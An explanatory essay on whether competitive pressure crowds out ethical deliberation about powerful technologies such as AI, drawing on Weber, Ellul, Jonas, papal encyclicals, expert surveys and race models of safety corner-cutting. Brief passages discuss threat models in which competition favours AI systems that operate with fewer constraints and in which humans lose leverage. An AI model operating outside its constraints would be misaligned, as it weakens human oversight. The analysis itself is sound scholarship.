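# Efficiency, short-term competition and ethical deliberation about powerful technology

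## The argument and the terms it uses

The claim that competition crowds out ethics belongs partly to the ethics of technology and partly to political economy. It holds that firms and states competing for customers or security would fall behind if they stopped to ask whether they should use a powerful new technology, so they drop the question, postpone it or overrule the people who raise it. Karl Marx made a version of this argument about Victorian factories, citing pottery owners who petitioned for a law limiting children's working hours because none of them would shorten the hours alone. Most people who make the argument today are thinking of artificial intelligence. The argument concerns transformative technologies, meaning those that change how a whole society works, produces or fights, as steam power did and as AI may.

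The argument is hard to test when stated loosely, because a critic can blame almost any bad decision on haste. Two definitions make it more precise. Ethical deliberation means asking whether, how and for whose benefit people should use a technology, at a time and by people able to change the decision. The condition about timing excludes much of what is called ethics. For example, a company whose ethics team delivers a careful report a month after the launch has not deliberated in this sense. Crowding out means that deliberation loses influence on decisions, whether or not anyone openly rejects ethics. Usually nobody does, and people simply meet to discuss the ethics after they have signed the contract.

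### The steps

1. Rivals survive by relative performance. A firm keeps its customers, and a state its security, by doing better than the others rather than by meeting some fixed standard.
2. Deliberation costs time now, while its benefits come late and go to everyone, including rivals who spent nothing on it.
3. Those who deliberate alone therefore lose ground.
4. Over time the practices that remain are those that favour speed, because slower organisations shrink or copy the faster ones.
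5. So by the time anyone puts the ethical question, the people in charge have already taken the decision it was about.

How far a pause sets a competitor back depends on its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next competitor. A company can debate a product for six months and still launch first if it is nine months ahead, but not if it is two weeks ahead. The argument is strongest where rivals are close together and the winner takes most of the gains, and weak where a firm has high profit margins and loyal customers.

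The second step depends on who benefits from caution. If the benefits go to everyone, rivals face a coordination problem: all would prefer joint restraint, but none gains by restraining itself alone. The usual result is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards because others have done so or may do so. But sometimes a cautious firm keeps some of the benefits. Customers may pay extra for a safe product, good staff may refuse to work for a reckless firm, and regulators may favour the careful one. Rivalry can then produce a race to the top, in which competitors raise their standards to win these rewards. Competition alone therefore does not determine whether an industry's standards will fall or rise.

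The fourth step can come about in two ways. In selection, the cautious firm goes bankrupt or a bolder one buys it, without any manager choosing speed over ethics. In anticipation, managers foresee the loss and drop the ethical question before they lose anything. A historian would look for evidence of selection in bankruptcies and takeovers, and for evidence of anticipation in letters and minutes where somebody writes "if we don't, they will."

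### Three explanations that travel together

People who make the argument rarely say which of three claims they mean by it, and the three call for different remedies.

The rivalry explanation is that actors skip deliberation because those who pause lose ground to those who do not. If so, removing the rivalry should bring deliberation back. A monopolist could deliberate without losing ground, and so could every firm in an industry where one binding rule slows them all equally. Proposals for pacing in AI (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and public decisions can keep up) mostly rest on this explanation. Their premise is that a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general AI models of its day, would be more careful if it knew that the others had to be.

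According to the short-horizon explanation, decision makers discount harms and benefits that fall after the next results, funding round or election. Monopoly would not fix this, because a chief executive with no competitors and two years left in the job has little reason to worry about year ten. Family or foundation owners who mean to keep the firm for generations, or officials with long mandates, should give more weight to the distant future. But their patience gives them reason to consider only harms that will eventually affect them, so an owner who plans centuries ahead may still ignore what happens to strangers.

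The efficiency explanation, which has roots in the work of the sociologist Max Weber and the French writer Jacques Ellul, is that people come to judge by output per unit of cost or time, so other questions no longer seem relevant. In that case, neither a common rule nor a patient owner would be enough to restore deliberation, because even a patient monopolist would still judge by throughput. Deliberation would return only if people who judged by some other standard had power over the decision. This explanation is the hardest of the three to test because it predicts that people will not think of certain questions, and the archive looks much the same when they did consider a question but saw no need to write it down.

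Some recent writing on AI already makes part of this distinction. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review of AI dangers, Grey and Segerie (2025) list "risk amplifiers" that make every other danger more likely and more severe. They distinguish race dynamics, the pressure to deploy before adequate testing, from corporate indifference, where companies accept known risks because profits are at stake. The distinction matters because a company can be indifferent even without competitors.

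### The modern form of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the starkest version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future population in which some agents spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as play, art and company, while others spend everything on growth. In an open contest, the second group outgrows the first, even if nobody would choose the resulting world. As a remedy, he proposed the largest possible version of the monopoly described in the rivalry explanation. He called it a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that could restrain such competition.

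Ten years later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extended the pattern well beyond evolution. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) described what he called multipolar traps, in which competitors get the chance to sacrifice some other value for more of the quality that the competition rewards. Those who take the chance prosper and the rest die out. In the end, everyone's relative position is roughly the same as before, but all are worse off. He also named forces that hold the traps back, including spare resources, physical limits to what anyone can sacrifice, and coordination through governments or guilds.

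Among the replies to the essay, the long blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes the objection most relevant to the third step above. It argues that Alexander's pessimism seems to require people to be 100 per cent selfish, and that the outcome changes if they are only 95 per cent selfish. The objection has some merit. A small willingness to make sacrifices can be enough to start a boycott, a union or a law, and once the law exists, selfish people obey it too. The objection is weaker where one defector can do the damage alone, or where the first to arrive takes everything, because the decency of most competitors doesn't stop the one who defects. Much of the dispute is about how close the actual world comes to perfect competition, which varies a great deal between industries.

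Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later went to work on AI governance at Google DeepMind, argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that technology shapes society and people shape technology, but at different scales of analysis. Choices and accidents are common at a small scale. Over long periods and across many societies, military and economic competition constrains the path technology takes, because societies that decline a useful technology tend to lose out to those that adopt it. His argument is therefore consistent with one country refusing a technology for decades.

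There is some statistical evidence on the mechanism for states. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, so leaders push adoption harder when the international system is more competitive. Milner and Solstad find that adoption speeds up in such periods. This supports the first step of the argument, but it also means that the pressure on states varies over time and is sometimes weak. The finding doesn't test the fifth step, because adoption data can't distinguish a government that adopted the railway quickly after a thorough public debate from one that adopted it without any debate.

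*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the argument to AI at length. In its central case, which is military, leaders who believe that automating weapons carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that abstaining carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war, may rationally automate. If all sides reason this way, all of them end up in greater danger. The paper's more distinctive claim is that competition selects among AI systems as well as companies, so systems that earn more or work with fewer constraints spread, whatever their makers would have preferred.

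One of their commercial examples shows how hard it is to distinguish the three explanations. By their account, Ford learned from safety tests around 1970 that the fuel tank of its Pinto could explode in a collision, calculated that a fix would cost $11 a car, and sold the car without it. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to competitive pressure. They may be right, but a manager who expected a successor to face the lawsuits would have done the same, and so would one who had come to see burns as a cost to weigh against $11. To know which explanation is correct, one would need to know what the people who made the decision said, and whether they would have acted differently with no rival in the market.

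The newest strand of the argument does not depend on a race. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour, thought and consent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the worry that as AI substitutes for each of these, the checks that depend on them weaken, so workers can no longer usefully strike, and consumers and voters matter less. The people who might have insisted on an answer to ethical questions would lose their leverage, which would crowd out deliberation more deeply than skipping a single discussion.

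### What AI experts make of the race

The study by Saeri and colleagues is the broadest recent survey of expert opinion on the subject. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after seeing one another's reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 participants from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. One was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing to build and deploy AI for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems.

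If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, at the top of the list alongside dangerous AI capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6 per cent, with a confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6. Saeri and colleagues explain the danger in almost the same way as the second and third steps of the argument, saying that a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while society at large benefits.

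However, when asked to suppose that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks, the panel lowered its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7 per cent. Its estimate for dangerous capabilities started higher and fell by about as many points, to 12 per cent. One participant thought there were "very easy things industry can do" to reduce competitive pressure, such as forming a mutual insurer through which developers would police one another. Another expected a worse version of what happened in the car and chemical industries, where firms had released products they knew to be harmful. The lower figure for competitive dynamics is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that governments and companies do act, and whether they can act together is in dispute.

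These are beliefs, and the panel was not neutral. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do. When all the experts chose their three greatest worries from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. They may have seen it more as a cause of other harms than as a harm in itself. One participant revised their scores for that reason, having decided that many severe scenarios trace back to corner-cutting under pressure.

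### Ignorance as a fourth possibility

People can fail to ask the right question even when nothing crowds it out. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that even a careful government with no rivals would face. Early in its life a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Later the effects are plain, but by then factories, habits, jobs and laws have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His well-known example is the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

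Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve this problem. He favored technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct, and he advised against letting a whole society depend on one option too soon.

Competition makes the dilemma worse. Rivals who deploy fast shorten the period in which change is easy, and they have little reason to fund the slow research that would reveal the effects. But the dilemma is a separate explanation from competition, and anyone judging a historical case has to rule it out first. If the decision-makers could not have known of the harm, competition was not what kept them from raising the question. The useful evidence about competition comes from cases in which someone knew of the harm, or had good reason to suspect it, and said so in time.

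### What would count against the argument

Restraint under strong rivalry would count against the argument. An example would be a firm or state that has a competitor close behind and no common rule to protect it, but still stops to ask whether it should go on, even though stopping puts it at a real disadvantage and there is a real chance it will decide not to continue. A few such cases would show that firms and states can resist the pressure, and many would suggest that the pressure was never very strong. If monopolists and unchallenged governments skip the ethical question about as often as hard-pressed competitors do, then rivalry is not the cause, and short horizons or the habit of judging by efficiency are more likely explanations.

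Defenders of the argument can explain away either finding if they can define rivalry after the event. They can say that a firm that paused must have had a comfortable lead, and that a monopolist that rushed must have feared some future entrant. Researchers can prevent this by judging the strength of the rivalry from what the decision makers believed at the time, before looking at what they did. Mistaken beliefs count too, because a government that wrongly thinks an enemy is close behind it is under the same pressure as one that is right. Because of Dafoe's point about scale, researchers also have to follow any country that held back long enough to learn whether others overtook it and whether it then gave in.

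People may raise the ethical question early, argue it properly before those with the power to stop the work, and still decide to go ahead. Such a decision may look like neglect, but it isn't, because competition did not keep them from asking the question, even if one thinks their answer badly wrong.

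## Efficiency as the standard of judgement

According to the efficiency explanation, people can stop asking ethical questions even when they have no rivals and no imminent deadline. Sociologists have made similar arguments for about a century, and since 2015 two popes have made the idea central to Catholic teaching on technology.

### Weber's two kinds of rationality

Max Weber drew the basic distinction between instrumental and value rationality in *Economy and Society*, which was published after his death in 1920. An instrumentally rational person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another, and gives up a goal that requires too great a sacrifice. A value-rational person acts on a conscious belief that an action is right in itself, whatever its chances of success. Weber knew that most conduct mixes the two, since people often choose their ends on principle and then calculate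 the means.

Suppose a town runs the only home-care service in its district and sends a carer every day to 600 old people who live alone. Each visit costs £20, or £12,000 a day in total. A supplier offers a sensor that detects falls for £3 per person per day, or £1,800. The sensor raises the alarm within a minute, whereas somebody who falls just after a visit may lie on the floor until the next one. An instrumentally rational official compares the falls detected per pound and finds the sensor far more efficient. If he is conscientious, he also counts loneliness to the extent that it leads to illness and hospital bills. A value-rational councillor starts from the belief that the town owes these people some human company. She considers the price when deciding how to arrange the visits, but not when deciding whether they should take place.

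The official and the councillor may well end up agreeing, for instance on sensors for everyone and longer visits twice a week, but different evidence would change their minds. A study showing that visits do nothing for health would persuade the official to end them, while the councillor would think it irrelevant. No competitor threatens this town, but the company that visits provide is still crowded out if the paper that goes to the council has columns for cost and falls and none for company. Nobody voted to leave it out, and the councillor can still raise it, but only by interrupting a discussion about cost and falls.

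Weber also saw that the contest is uneven, because acting on principle always looks somewhat irrational to someone who calculates, and the more absolute the principle, the more irrational it looks. The councillor can therefore lose the argument even if nobody refutes her.

Weber was less clear about whether the habit of calculation can survive without competition. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), he argued that Puritans first worked methodically for religious reasons, and that the method outlasted the faith. But he added that a manufacturer who ignores the market's rules for long goes out of business, which is the rivalry explanation. Perhaps rivalry teaches people to judge by efficiency, and they then apply that standard where they have no rivals, such as in a town council. The efficiency explanation is distinctive in claiming that people apply the standard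 even without competition.

### Ellul and the one best means

Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964), extended the idea from the economy to the whole of life. He defined "technique" as "the totality of methods, rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" at a given stage of development, in any field (quoted in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*). The term covers advertising campaigns and runners' training plans as well as machines such as the steam engine.

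Ellul thought that technique leaves people nothing to choose. He argued that people measure the available methods and find that one is best. Preferring another method then looks foolish, and adopting the best one is no more a choice than agreeing that four is greater than three. No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010) reprints the passage in which he calls the human being "a device for recording effects and results" and adds that a machine could do the same job. Each new method also creates problems that only further methods can solve, as cars created the need for traffic engineering. In his view, a person who refuses technique keeps his freedom but has to compete with a power against which he has no defence. Ellul, like Weber, therefore uses competition to explain why holdouts fail.

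Ellul's argument is weakest where it treats the choice of method as mechanical, because the best method depends on what one measures. A hospital can rank surgical methods by survival, cost, pain or days in bed and get a different answer each time. Someone has to decide which of these to measure, and that decision is partly ethical. Ellul's defenders can answer that people usually pick whatever is easiest to count, which is a more modest and more believable claim than his.

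### Jonas and distant consequences

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the fault lay in ethics itself. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that the older moral rules, such as telling the truth, keeping promises and loving one's neighbour, governed dealings between people who were alive at the same time and mostly lived near each other. Those rules were adequate while the effects of people's actions stayed local. Nature did not need human care, and a good person could act well without expert knowledge.

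The effects of modern technology accumulate, spread across the world and sometimes cannot be undone. Someone can therefore meet every traditional duty and still help to ruin the conditions of life for people born two centuries later. Jonas proposed a new duty, to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Because our power to act exceeds our ability to predict the consequences, he also advised giving forecasts of harm more weight than forecasts of benefit when humanity's existence is at stake.

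A patient monopolist with no interest in cutting costs could fail Jonas's test because its directors have never thought they owe anything to people not yet born. His rule for forecasts is harder to defend. There are often frightening forecasts both for using a technology and for doing without it, and then the rule doesn't settle the choice. It works best for the narrow class of dangers he had in mind, where only one option risks everything.

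### *Rerum Novarum* and labour law

Popes are useful sources here because they do not sell products or run for re-election. Their encyclicals, which are formal letters to the bishops and nowadays to everyone else, are among the forms of ethical teaching least exposed to commercial competition.

In *Rerum Novarum* (May 1891), Leo XIII complained that the end of the guilds had left industrial workers exposed to "the hardheartedness of employers and the greed of unchecked competition", while a few rich men controlled trade and hiring. He also called it shameful to value workers only for their physical strength. He therefore demanded that miners work shorter hours than others and that children stay out of factories until their bodies and minds were ready.

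Leo answered the still common argument that any wage is fair if both sides agreed to it. He wrote that a man's labour is his own, so in that respect he may sell it cheaply. But the man also needs the wage to live, and if he accepts too little because no employer offers more, he is the victim of force. A just wage must at least support a frugal worker. Leo thought the state could step in where nothing else would prevent the harm, though he preferred boards and associations for matters such as hours and factory hygiene. He rejected socialism and defended private property at length.

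In UnHerd's *Pope Leo’s unfashionable universalism* (2026), a columnist reads the letter as saying that market societies produce conflict because people act rationally within the rules. That would make Leo XIII an early supporter of the rivalry explanation, which is consistent with his remark about competition. But he also wrote that it was a great mistake to think the classes were naturally hostile to each other. He seems to have thought that bad institutions had set them at odds and that better ones could reconcile them.

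It is hard to establish how far the letter changed the law, and Catholic writers tend to claim more influence for it than they demonstrate. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, the 2026 encyclical on AI, Leo XIV writes that the unions, cooperatives and other bodies that grew out of this tradition "contributed decisively to improving labor legislation", but he gives no example. The letter cannot have caused the British limits on child labour, which Parliament had begun to pass long before 1891. Irish Jesuits' *A retrospective on Rerum Novarum* describes a young reader who dismissed the letter in the early twentieth century. He thought that it did not explain how workers were to get a living wage, and that English laws and unions had already won much of the rest. He later considered it a masterpiece.

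The best-known claim that Leo's letter influenced policy concerns Australia's Harvester case of 1907. Henry Bournes Higgins, a judge of the new federal arbitration court, had to decide whether a maker of farm machinery paid "fair and reasonable" wages. His test was what a worker needed to live in a civilised community, including a condition of "frugal comfort", a phrase very close to the English translation of the letter that circulated in 1891. Bob Hawke, a former prime minister, said that rereading the judgment felt like looking at a rephrasing of the encyclical, according to The Catholic Weekly's *The papal encyclical that helped set Australia’s national wage*. A writer in Eureka Street states outright that the letter influenced Higgins. The Record's *Harvester minimum wage case commemorated and invoked on its 110th anniversary* reports that a Catholic employment council cited Hawke and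 a former High Court judge in support of the same link in a submission on the minimum wage.

The resemblance does not prove that Higgins took the idea from Leo, since many people were arguing for a living wage by 1907. The council also had an interest in the answer. The law Higgins was applying gave manufacturers relief from a duty if they paid fair wages, at a time when a tariff shielded them from foreign competition. He could impose a moral standard partly because the state had already reduced the competition they faced.

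The link is firmer in the United States. John A. Ryan, a priest and economist, based his book *A Living Wage* (1906) on Leo's teaching and then drafted the minimum-wage bill for women and minors that Minnesota passed in 1913. The letter also meant that, after 1891, reformers within the Church could quote the pope in their support. Pius XI (1931) recalled in *Quadragesimo Anno* that earlier Catholic reformers had been rejected as dangerous innovators and obstructed by their own associates.

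### The technocratic paradigm

Francis (2015), in *Laudato si*, a letter mostly about the environment, shifted the emphasis from greed to a way of thinking. He calls it the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating everything, including people, as formless material to control and transform. People who think this way make decisions that seem purely technical but also determine what kind of society gets built. Specialisation makes this worse because each expert looks at one part and nobody is responsible for the larger question. Benedict XVI had already warned in 2009 against making efficiency and utility the only test of truth. *Technocratic Paradigms in Recent Encyclicals (part 1 of 4)* points out that neither pope was attacking technology itself.

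Francis is less consistent about causes. In one paragraph he quotes the theologian Romano Guardini, who thought that technology ultimately advances for the sake of power, not for profit or human well-being. In the next he writes that the economy accepts every technical advance "with a view to profit". Taxes and fines might change a great deal if the motive is profit, but they would change little if Guardini was right. Francis doubts that law would be enough in a corrupt culture, and calls for a cultural revolution and a slower pace. But he insists that people are free to limit and direct technology, and gives the example of cooperatives of small producers that choose less polluting methods.

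### *Magnifica Humanitas*

In paragraph 92 of his encyclical dated 15 May 2026, Leo XIV describes the technocratic paradigm as letting "the logic of efficiency, control and profit alone" shape decisions. The word "alone" leaves room for efficiency as one consideration among others. He objects to people making it the standard for everything and letting it settle what matters and what they can discard. A commentator in Avvenire's *Non era il vapore ma l’etica* (2026) takes this to be the encyclical's most original philosophical point. On that reading, Leo is describing both an economic arrangement and a way of thinking in which whatever nobody can quantify no longer counts as relevant information.

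Leo gives the example of an organisation that lets an algorithm decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service. The exclusion of some applicants then looks neutral and objective. Nobody takes responsibility for the judgement, so rejected applicants find it hard to object. People stop raising the ethical question, even though no one has argued against it.

In paragraph 106, Leo argues that technology grows faster than the awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions that might govern it, so adopting AI more slowly can at times be "an exercise of responsible care for the human family". He adds that abstract appeals to ethics are not enough, and asks for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do their job. In the next paragraph, he objects to developers' efforts to align AI with human values on the grounds that a more moral AI is of little use if a few people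 decide what counts as moral.

In paragraph 110, Leo uses "disarming" AI to mean freeing it from the mentality of armed competition, which includes the commercial and intellectual race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets as well as the military one. He says that disarming AI does not mean rejecting it. Later he treats this rivalry and the pursuit of efficiency as parts of one problem, describing a modern Tower of Babel made up of the technocratic paradigm and a clash between powers that want supremacy. He also warns that cutting labour costs may look advantageous in the short term but damage society later.

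The explanations are hard to combine because their remedies conflict. If rivalry causes the damage, a single dominant developer could take time to deliberate. But Leo wants AI to be free from monopoly as well as from the race. That leaves only agreement among many developers and states, which brings back the coordination problem. His proposals about measurement are easier to act on. He wants companies to count the quality of work among their indicators of success, and governments to use other measures alongside GDP. He also wants employers who automate to take verifiable steps to protect jobs and retrain staff.

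Bazela (2026), in *From Rerum Novarum to Magnifica Humanitas*, reads the letter as a warning against technological determinism, the belief that society must accept whatever technology brings. Leo and Ellul describe the habit of mind in similar terms, but on this reading Leo, unlike Ellul, thinks people can still decide otherwise.

### An AI developer at the Vatican

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, spoke at the presentation. A Vatican official acknowledged that the invitation was unusual, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership*. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every frontier AI company, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing".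 He listed the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He said these incentives will always influence the people in these companies, however sincere they are, so he asked for informed outside critics to tell the companies when they are failing.

Olah mostly described rivalry and did not mention efficiency as a standard of judgement. Pride and ambition fit none of the three explanations neatly, since a researcher with no competitor may still want to be the one who built the technology. An admission like this from an insider is stronger evidence than the same charge from an opponent, though candour also carries little risk for a company and may improve its reputation. Wagman (2026) paired the admission with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

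Olah's request for outside critics meets only half of the definition of ethical deliberation. Critics can ask the right questions, but unless they can also delay or stop a release, the company can proceed regardless. Leo's call for law and independent oversight goes further.

### Can anyone test the claim?

Ellul's version is almost impossible to refute. If a country adopts a technology, that counts as confirmation, and if it refuses, a defender can always say that some other technique, of administration or persuasion, proved more efficient. Early critics saw the problem. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference at which Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that Ellul's notion of technique was too broad. Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar who agreed with much of the argument, said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

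The best reply is to drop the grand thesis and defend only the claim that when people start to measure or price something, they ask fewer questions about whatever they have not measured, even with no rival present. An experiment in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, comes close to testing this. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

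None of these parents was competing with anybody. Many of them had probably felt that being late wronged the teacher, and then came to see lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered another explanation, that the fine taught parents that nothing worse would happen to them. A parent's decision to arrive late is also very different from a board's decision about whether to build a transformative technology. Still, the study is some evidence that a price can change the question people ask, and that the change can persist after the price is removed.

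Economists have a sensible answer to the charge that calculation leaves out morality: they can include moral concerns in the calculation. An analyst can count lives, give extra weight to gains for the poor, and rule out any saving that would violate certain rights. In the home-care example, the council could ask the old people what the visits are worth to them and include that value in its calculation. Leo's proposals about GDP and corporate indicators take the same approach.

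Putting a number on a value can fail to protect it. A manager who weighs burns against an $11 part has counted the victims, but counting them doesn't protect them, because a calculation with no fixed limit on burns will justify some number of them. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that every safety budget implies a price for a life, so refusing to state the price only hides it. They are right about budgets, but analysts usually work with the options and measures their clients give them, and a client who wants to know how to build something seldom pays for a study of whether to build it. Cost-benefit analysis can include moral ends if someone with power over the decision insists on them, a requirement that is also part of the efficiency explanation.

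The most serious objection is that efficiency has moral value of its own. In Libertad Digital's *Agua de Trara* (2026), a Spanish critic of Leo XIV lists inventions of the past 250 years, including the steam engine, vaccines, anaesthesia, fertilisers and the mobile phone. He argues that people could misuse any of them, but that together they have improved life enormously, even in the poorest countries. He adds that productivity makes societies more equal, while redistribution spreads poverty. The popes accept much of this: Francis expresses gratitude for modern medicine and engineering, and Leo says that technology has greatly improved living conditions. They disagree with the critic about whether the benefits spread by themselves. His list cannot settle that, because many of these inventions spread through societies that also had unions, factory laws and public health services, and it does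 not separate the effects of the inventions from those of the institutions.

The objection does not depend on history, however. Suppose a health service has £1 million to spend, and one treatment saves a life for every £50,000 while another saves one for every £10,000. The first would save 20 people and the second 100, so if a minister chooses the first for sentimental reasons, 80 more people die. Anyone who treats efficiency as merely cold has to answer this argument. The same reasoning supports much of the case for speed, since people also die while a useful medicine waits for approval.

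But the minister's sum is itself a moral argument, because choosing lives saved as the measure depends on the conviction that every life counts equally. If the service judged itself by spending per patient, the same desire to avoid waste could lead it to prefer the treatment after which patients die soonest.

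## Rivalry and caution in a model and in experiments

According to the rivalry explanation, people recognize the ethical question but skip it because stopping to answer it would make them lose the race. Economists can quantify that claim with a simple game. Other researchers have looked for the effect in seminary students, paid volunteers and language models.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can review its product for dangers before launch or skip the review. The chance of a disaster is 5 per cent if both review, 20 per cent if one skips and 30 per cent if both skip. If there is no disaster, one developer wins the prize. Their chances are equal if they made the same choice, but if only one skipped the review, that developer wins nine times in ten. If there is a disaster, nobody wins the prize and each developer loses 100, 200 or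 300, depending on how bad it considers a disaster to be. The table gives the average result for one developer in these cases.

| Cost of a disaster to each | Both review | Skips alone | Reviews alone | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 52 | −12 | 5 |
| 200 | 37.5 | 32 | −32 | −25 |
| 300 | 32.5 | 12 | −52 | −55 |

For example, if a disaster subtracts 100 from a developer's payoff, a developer that skips alone has an expected payoff of 52. It avoids disaster 80 per cent of the time and then has a 90 per cent chance of winning the prize of 100, so its expected winnings are 72. Its expected loss from disaster is 20.

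At that cost, each developer does better by skipping review whatever the other does. It can expect 52 rather than 42.5 if the other reviews, and 5 rather than −12 if the other skips. So both skip and can expect 5 each, when they could have expected 42.5 each if both had reviewed. An inspector who assured each developer that the other was reviewing would not help, because skipping is still the better choice against a developer who reviews. A fine of 20 for skipping would make reviewing the better choice in either case.

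At a cost of 200, each developer does best by doing what the other does, and the inspector would be enough. Without an inspector, a developer should review only if it thinks there is at least a 56 per cent chance that the other will review too. At a cost of 300, reviewing is always the better choice, so neither developer needs to know anything about the other.

The trap therefore depends on how much the developers think they themselves would lose in the disaster. If the public would also suffer a loss of 10,000, its expected loss rises from 500 when both developers review to 3,000 when both skip, but the table stays the same because it leaves out the public's losses. Leaders who expect to die with everyone else in the disaster have much more reason for caution, which is partly why some critics call an AI race between states self-defeating.

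The better choice also depends on how much skipping raises the chance of winning. If a lone skipper won six times in ten rather than nine, reviewing would be better even at a cost of 100.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30 per cent risk.

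A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, represents how much skill matters. Cutting corners can add at most 1 to a team's score, so it seldom changes the winner when µ is 10 but nearly always can when µ is 0.1.

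Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also runs an extra risk of ε in the one in n races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that value exceeds 1.

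With µ and e both at 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when two are competing and 0.2 when five are. With five teams, each would win only one race in five, so it seldom faces the results of its own recklessness. But a given cut in safety improves its chances of winning by as much as it does with two teams.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable one always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity e. It gives up just enough precaution that the team behind no longer finds overtaking worth the risk. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk.

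Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is safer when teams don't know their relative positions. A team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take risks, and neither does a leader that doesn't know a rival is close behind.

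There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, and both µ (the importance of skill) and e (enmity) at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if teams know everyone's capability and 78 per cent if they know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

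This is consistent with the game with two developers, where an inspector could sometimes rescue both, because that inspector reported whether a rival was being careful, whereas the teams in the model learn how close their rivals are. The difference matters to a government that wants inspections, but the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, since anyone who sees a laboratory's safety tests also learns something about what it has built. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

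Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out most of ethical deliberation. Every team builds the AI and chooses only how carefully, so no team can decide that it would be better not to build it.

### Safety that helps to win

In an online exchange about the AI race, a critic of Dafoe's objected that competition often rewards safety, as it does with cars and baby products. Dafoe replied that he meant the safety that doesn't help a competitor win. A company will fix a chatbot that gives its customers dangerous medical advice, because they would otherwise leave. It gains much less from preventing a customer from using the chatbot to harm a stranger. Rivalry erodes only this second kind of safety. AI companies that promise a race to the top hope to make competition reward more of it.

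Even a precaution that protects the buyer may not help sell the product. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only 2 per cent of its buyers bought them.

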